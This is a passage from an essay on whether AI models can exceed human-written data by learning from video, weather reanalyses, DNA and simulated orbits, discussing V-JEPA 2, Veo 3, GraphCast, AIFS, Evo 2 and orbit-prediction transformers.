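2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives these lists and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the lists for the hidden blocks.
4. Another copy of the encoder, which sees the whole clip, supplies the target lists.
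5. The training program adjusts the encoder and the predictor to bring the predictions closer to the targets.

Write x for the visible part of the clip, y for the whole clip, Δ for the hidden positions, E for the encoder, P for the predictor and Ē for the copy. The loss adds up the absolute differences over the hidden blocks:

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

An encoder that gave the same numbers for every video would bring this loss to zero without learning anything. To prevent that, the training program sets the copy's parameters to a slowly changing average of the encoder's instead of adjusting them directly.

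Encoding the position of each leaf would only raise the loss, so training favors an encoder that leaves it out. The encoder may also leave out something that matters later, such as a hairline crack in a cup. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that any system built on the encoder can use only the information the encoder keeps.

*InternVideo-Next* (2026) describes a model that also learns from unlabelled public video by predicting representations, and reports better results than earlier models of its size. *World Models* (2026), a survey, still presents V-JEPA 2 as a leading example of this approach.

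### Planning with a robot arm

V-JEPA 2 could fill in missing parts of a video, but planning requires a model to predict the effects of actions. Assran and colleagues kept its encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and records of the arm's movements. The videos included both successful and failed attempts, which were not labeled as such.

To have the system move a cup, the researchers give it a picture of the goal. The system generates hundreds of possible movements, predicts the result of each and keeps those whose results are closest to the goal. It refines them over several rounds, makes one movement, takes a new picture and repeats the process.

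The team compared this system, V-JEPA 2-AC, with two others. Cosmos is a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, and Octo imitates recorded robot movements. The team trained both further on robot-arm data. The table gives success rates over ten attempts in one of the two test laboratories, neither of which appears in the robot data.

| Task | Octo | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|---|
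| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 0% | 50% |

The comparison with Octo is more relevant to the imitation ceiling because Octo copies movements, including bad ones, while V-JEPA 2-AC predicts consequences and can learn from a failure what to avoid. However, ten attempts are very few. V-JEPA 2-AC even did better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one, although it was given intermediate goal pictures for the longer task.

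V-JEPA 2-AC outperformed Cosmos partly because it was faster. It took 16 seconds to choose each action while considering 800 candidates per round, whereas Cosmos took 4 minutes with 80 candidates per round. The researchers had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked for V-JEPA 2-AC, and they say its prediction errors accumulate when it plans further ahead. In *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, Majumdar thinks abstract prediction has its clearest advantage in long tasks.

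V-JEPA 2 also set a record at predicting what a person filmed in a kitchen would do one second later. Its top five predictions included the right action 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the previous best model. Larger versions did better, but accuracy fell when the model predicted further ahead.

Tasks such as picking up a cup cannot reveal a limit near human ability, because almost any adult can do them ten times out of ten.

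### Mazes and other puzzles in Veo 3

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) make a broader claim for pixel prediction in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They gave a picture and a written instruction to Veo 3, a video generator from their employer, Google DeepMind, and examined the eight-second video it produced. They report that Veo 3 could outline objects, model floating and burning, and solve simple visual puzzles without special training for these tasks. They compare the successive frames to the steps a language model writes out when working through a problem.

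In one test, a red circle had to travel through a maze to a green one without crossing a wall. On mazes five squares wide, Veo 3 produced a correct video in at least one of ten attempts 78% of the time. Its predecessor, Veo 2, did so 14% of the time and often broke the rules early in the video. Veo 3's success rate on a single attempt must be lower, about 14% if all the mazes were equally hard and the attempts independent.

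For many of the other tasks, Wiedemer and colleagues count one success in twelve attempts as a sign of the ability. That standard is lenient but reasonable for testing whether a skill exists at all. Rewording the instruction changed the score on one set of symmetry puzzles by 64 percentage points.

The Veo 3 results don't isolate what a model learns from video, because a language model rewrites each instruction before Veo receives it. The researchers think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that also accepts images, couldn't reliably solve the mazes from pictures alone. Given the mazes as text, it beat Veo 3 on the small ones but did worse on the largest. Working in pictures therefore seems to help with some problems, although an ordinary maze-solving program would solve all of these mazes.

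It is also unclear how much physics models learn from video. In an essay on world models, Peike Li argues that a model can predict the next frame well without getting the underlying world right. A model could generate a convincing splash because it was trained on many splashes, but fail with an unfamiliar liquid.

### Does video improve reasoning in text?

Patel reports that a Google DeepMind researcher who works on video and audio has the impression that adding footage to training does not improve a model's answers to written questions, as it might if footage taught things that text leaves out. The researcher's explanation is that text reaches a model as meaningful units, while images and video arrive as compressed pixels, so little carries over from one to the other. This is a second-hand remark rather than a measured result.

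DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash partly on images, but it also changed other things, so the model's results don't show what effect the images had. Transfer from language models and web data to robots looks more promising. Levine's company builds its robot model on Google's language model Gemma, and he says that adding web data to robot training helps robots cope with new situations.

Some evidence suggests that models develop similar internal representations from text and images, and that the similarity grows as models become more capable. Four MIT researchers proposed this idea in 2024, and Quanta Magazine reports a lively debate about it. If the idea is right, transfer should be possible, but video may have less to add because models have already learned much of the same structure from text.

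The cost can be estimated with the scaling law. Suppose one video token improves text prediction as much as c text tokens. The amount of text in the formula then becomes

D = D_text + c · D_video

The earlier stand-in for GPT-4 is trained on 5.8 trillion text tokens. If c is 1/100, adding ten times as many video tokens would have the same effect as adding 10% more text, lowering the text loss by about 0.0015 nats. Training would take 11 times as much computation. Using that computation for a larger model and more text instead would lower the loss about 20 times as much.

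The value of c is invented. It could be much higher for questions about space and motion, or negative if video takes up parameters that the model needs for text. A good test would be to train models of the same size on the same text, with and without video, and compare their written answers on mechanics, geometry and unrelated subjects. A third model, trained with extra text instead of video, would show whether video improves the answers in ways that more text could not.

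### Footage that people choose

People also decide what most videos show. About half of V-JEPA 2's training samples came from two collections of YouTube videos, one of them tutorials, and another quarter were still photographs. From the larger YouTube collection, the researchers selected scenes that resembled those in existing datasets, mainly of human activities. In a separate comparison, this selection raised a smaller model's average score by 1.4 points. OpenAI included anime in Sora's training data partly because users enjoy making it, although Peebles doubts that a model can learn much about aerodynamics from a flying dragon.

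A model trained on video can learn physical regularities that the person filming didn't know about, such as how water splashes, because nobody edits these in an ordinary shot. But some videos do contain edits and tricks, and a perfect predictor of video would reproduce them. For example, it would cut from raw dough to a finished loaf in a cooking video, and show an actor flying without visible wires in an action film.

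The objective ceiling therefore still applies to the skills that people show on film, though not to physical events. A model that copied tennis footage perfectly would play like the players in it. The output ceiling also applies, since a generated video of a mathematician at a blackboard would tend to show ordinary mathematics even if the model could do better. The soft ceiling may be a bigger problem for video than for text, because so much of the loss on pixels comes from texture and noise. Predicting abstract representations instead of pixels is an attempt to reduce that problem.

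The information ceiling also remains, but it depends on what cameras record instead of what people write. A video of someone taking a pill doesn't show what happens in the blood, though scientific instruments record some of what cameras miss. The discovery ceiling is harder to judge. Footage shows the results of actions that somebody chose to take, and V-JEPA 2 needed records of a robot's movements before it could plan. But LeCun points out that astronomers learned to predict how the planets move without being able to change their motion.

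## Scientific measurements as training data

Thermometers, telescopes and DNA sequencers produce long sequences of data that no person composed. A model that learns to predict them has no writer to imitate, so its ability would be limited by what the instruments recorded rather than by anyone's skill. It might also predict well without finding the laws behind the data.

### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasters traditionally estimate the current state of the atmosphere and use a supercomputer to solve the equations for how it will change. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the most accurate systems of this kind.

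Machine-learned forecasting systems need a record of past weather. Raw observations leave gaps, because stations, balloons and satellites cover only some places at any moment. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts fills the gaps by reanalysis, in which a program combines the observations from each 12-hour window with an earlier forecast from its physical model. The resulting archive, ERA5, contains complete maps of the atmosphere going back decades.

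Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained *GraphCast*, a neural network, on the ERA5 maps from 1979 to 2017. It predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier. It then uses its prediction as the current weather and repeats the step, so 40 steps make a 10-day forecast. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted map and the ERA5 map for the same time. During training, the researchers gradually lengthened the forecasts from one step to twelve, which made GraphCast more accurate at longer range.

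GraphCast beat ECMWF's best single forecast on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time. The scoring could explain part of this, because squared error favors a blurred average of the possible futures, and ECMWF's physical model doesn't blur its forecasts. But when Lam and colleagues blurred each forecast by the amount that most improved its score, GraphCast still won on 88.0% of the combinations.

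Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, avoided the blur by using diffusion, the method behind Sora. Their network makes 50 different forecasts from different random noise. To score such a set, let X and X′ be two forecasts drawn at random from it, and y what actually happened. The score is

E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

A lower score is better. The first term raises the score for misses and the second lowers it for variety among the forecasts, so a set of forecasts scores best on average when it reflects the true probabilities. GenCast scored significantly better than ECMWF's set of 50 physics-based forecasts on 97.4% of 1,320 measures.

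ECMWF introduced a machine-learned system, AIFS, in February 2025 and added a version that makes sets of forecasts that July. It runs both alongside its physical model. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS's errors are typically 5–15% smaller than the physical model's for forecasts several days ahead. AIFS predicts the positions of tropical cyclones much better but tends to underestimate their strength. Lang and Magnusson found in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the physical forecasts were still better for wind speeds 10 metres above the ground.

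### How the student beat its teacher

A network can beat the physical model that helped produce its training data because it was not trained to copy that model's forecasts. Suppose the physical model predicts on Monday that Paris will reach 24 degrees on Thursday, and thermometers then show 27. The reanalysis for Thursday will be close to 27, because it uses Thursday's observations. A network trained to predict Thursday's map from Monday's therefore learns from a more accurate target than the physical model's forecast. Similarly, a journalist's report contains outcomes that the journalist could not have foreseen.

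The network has no such advantage over the reanalysis itself. ECMWF lists the quality of the training data as a limit on AIFS. If the reanalysis were always a degree too warm in some valley, a network that matched it perfectly would be too warm there as well, and a test against the reanalysis would not reveal the error. Lang and Magnusson therefore also compared forecasts with balloon and weather-station measurements. AIFS still did better on temperature near the ground, and on rain and snow in the first half of the forecast period.

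AIFS also depends on the physical model every day, because each forecast starts from a physics-based estimate of the present weather. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when ECMWF changed how it makes this estimate, the first version's errors in temperature near the ground grew by up to 20%. They trained the second version on some of the new estimates, which removed most of the problem, and ECMWF introduced the new estimation method and the second version together in May 2026.

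Other systems rely less on the physical model. *Aardvark weather* (2024) describes one that learned from reanalysis but makes its forecasts directly from observations. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) examines one that learns directly from satellite and ground measurements.

Researchers disagree about whether machine-learned systems can forecast weather more extreme than any in their training data. A team led by Zhongwei Zhang found that ECMWF's physics-based forecast beat GraphCast and other neural networks on record heat, cold and wind. According to Moneycab's *Physikbasierte Wettermodelle bei Extremereignissen zuverlässiger als KI*, the networks underestimated the records, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. The team thinks this is because the laws of physics still hold in unprecedented conditions, while a network has to extrapolate.

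Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that such studies compare single forecasts that aim at different things. For example, if there is a 10% chance of a record 42 degrees and a 90% chance of 36, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 36.6, which misses the record even though it reflects the right odds. Wessel and colleagues tested networks that forecast probabilities, and these beat ECMWF's set of physical forecasts on record heat in every region and at every lead time they considered. This answers much of the objection for heat, but not for cold or wind.

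### Mutations in DNA

Evo 2, a 2025 model from the Arc Institute, learned to predict the next token in DNA sequences, where each token is one of four chemical letters. *From rules to foundation models* reports that it was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters from more than 100,000 genomes, including those of bacteria, plants, animals and the viruses that infect bacteria. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and can process a million letters at once.

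Evolution selected these examples. A mutation that breaks an essential protein tends to disappear, because its carriers leave fewer descendants. A model that learns which sequences are common therefore also learns something about which ones work. To judge a mutation, a researcher computes

Δ = log p(mutated sequence) − log p(original sequence)

A strongly negative Δ means the mutation makes the sequence much less like DNA that has survived, which suggests the mutation is harmful. The model needs no examples labelled as harmful or harmless.

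*Beyond the Black Box* tests this on mutations in ACVRL1, a gene linked to an inherited disorder of the blood vessels. The 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 ranked a harmful mutation as worse than a harmless one in about 80% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 66% to 92%) because only 13 of the 309 mutations were classed as harmless. On 39 mutations that several programs could score, Evo 2 ranked 71% of pairs correctly, compared with 94% for AlphaMissense, a program built for mutations that change one building block of a protein.

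Evo 2 is more useful for mutations that specialised programs can't score. *Computational Characterization of Pathogenic LMNA Missense Variants* cites a benchmark in which Evo 2 beat established methods on mutations that insert, delete or duplicate letters within genes, though not on single-letter changes. But the review *Advancing bioinformatics with language models* says models used in this way often do worse on rare mutations than methods that draw directly on evolutionary comparisons.

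Evo 2 can also generate new DNA. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* warns that many tests of this ability may partly measure recall, because the training data contains closely related sequences.

Nobody can judge a mutation unaided by reading thousands of letters of DNA, so Evo 2 easily exceeds unaided human ability at this task. But the genomes it was trained on still limit it, because evolution doesn't remove every mutation that harms patients. A mutation that causes illness only in old age may have little effect on how many children its carriers have, so its harm may leave little trace in the genomes that survive.

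### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler's ellipses describe where a planet will go, while Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and also applies to tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming that the planets stood still.

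Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun from their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict this force, giving it the right answer at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits. Its predictions were poor, although a model already organised around Newton's law should have needed few examples. The researchers then fine-tuned it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for a simple formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and all five were wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the researchers ran the same search on the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

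A planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass, since heavy and light planets follow nearly the same path. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this to keep the test fair. In the first test, they rescaled the forces so that mass no longer mattered. In the second, they included two true forces from each test system in the training data, so the model only had to work out the effect of distance.

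*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) attributes the failure partly to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the transformer had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. It learned this only roughly.

Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions they could see. With 100 positions, a transformer's internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost exactly and the force less precisely. With only two, it encoded the force almost exactly and the ellipse less precisely. The equation of motion suggests why. Over a short time Δt,

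next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × force / mass

A network given only two positions has to work out the last term, while one given a hundred can continue the curve. Using more positions also made the predictions more accurate, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. So in this experiment, training for the best predictions would have favoured Kepler's description over Newton's.

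This qualifies Yudkowsky's argument that predicting events requires a model of their causes. Training rewards a model for finding the cause only if no simpler description predicts the data as well. A model that learned the simpler description may do as well as one that learned the cause until someone asks a new kind of question, such as how a spacecraft would move when it fires its engine.

### Can a language model use what measurements contain?

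GraphCast can't answer questions about chemistry, and Evo 2 can't explain in English why a mutation is harmful. Vafa and colleagues also tested whether general language models could apply the physics in their training text to raw measurements. For each of five simulated solar systems, they gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun and the force at 10 of them, then asked for the forces at the rest. They labelled the forces only as "outcomes" in the prompt.

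Most of the predictions were poor, although the calculation is easy for anyone who recognises the problem. In the published example, multiplying a given force by the squared distance from the sun gives about 0.0212, and dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at any other point gives the force there. The models' training text must have described the inverse-square law many times, but the models did not apply it reliably. But the test was small, and newer models might do better.

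Training a language model on measurements has worked on a small scale. In an experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, a model trained on distances to an unnamed city identified the city. But the model already knew about that city, and it did not have to discover a new law.

Scientific datasets can also be very large. Each of GraphCast's training maps contains about 236 million numbers, and 39 years of maps at six-hour intervals contain roughly 13 trillion. At one token per number, that is more than twice as many tokens as were used to train the model used earlier as a stand-in for GPT-4. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that tokens are also a poor format for such data. Letting a language model query a separate weather model would take less computation, but the language model would then learn nothing about the atmosphere beyond the answers it receives.

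A language model that directed experiments could choose the measurements that best distinguish between two theories. FunSearch did something similar in mathematics, where a program could score each attempt. In experimental science, the score has to come from a laboratory, a simulator or patients. Ineffable Intelligence is still only planning its system for learning from its own actions.

### Scarce data and patterns without names

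Weather is unusually well suited to this kind of training because many countries have measured it in standard ways for decades. Even so, GraphCast's 39 years of training data contain only about 57,000 six-hourly maps, most of them very similar to the maps just before and after, and nobody can take more measurements of past weather. When ECMWF trained the second version of AIFS, it had so little winter data of the new kind that a small loss of accuracy remained in the Arctic.

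A network may also learn a pattern that nobody can put into words. Liu and colleagues could look for the force inside their transformers because Newton had already defined it, and they point out that their method works only if researchers know what to look for. Meteorologists can use AIFS's better forecasts of a cyclone's path without knowing which regularities in the data the forecasts rely on. Until someone describes those regularities in writing, a language model can't learn them from text.
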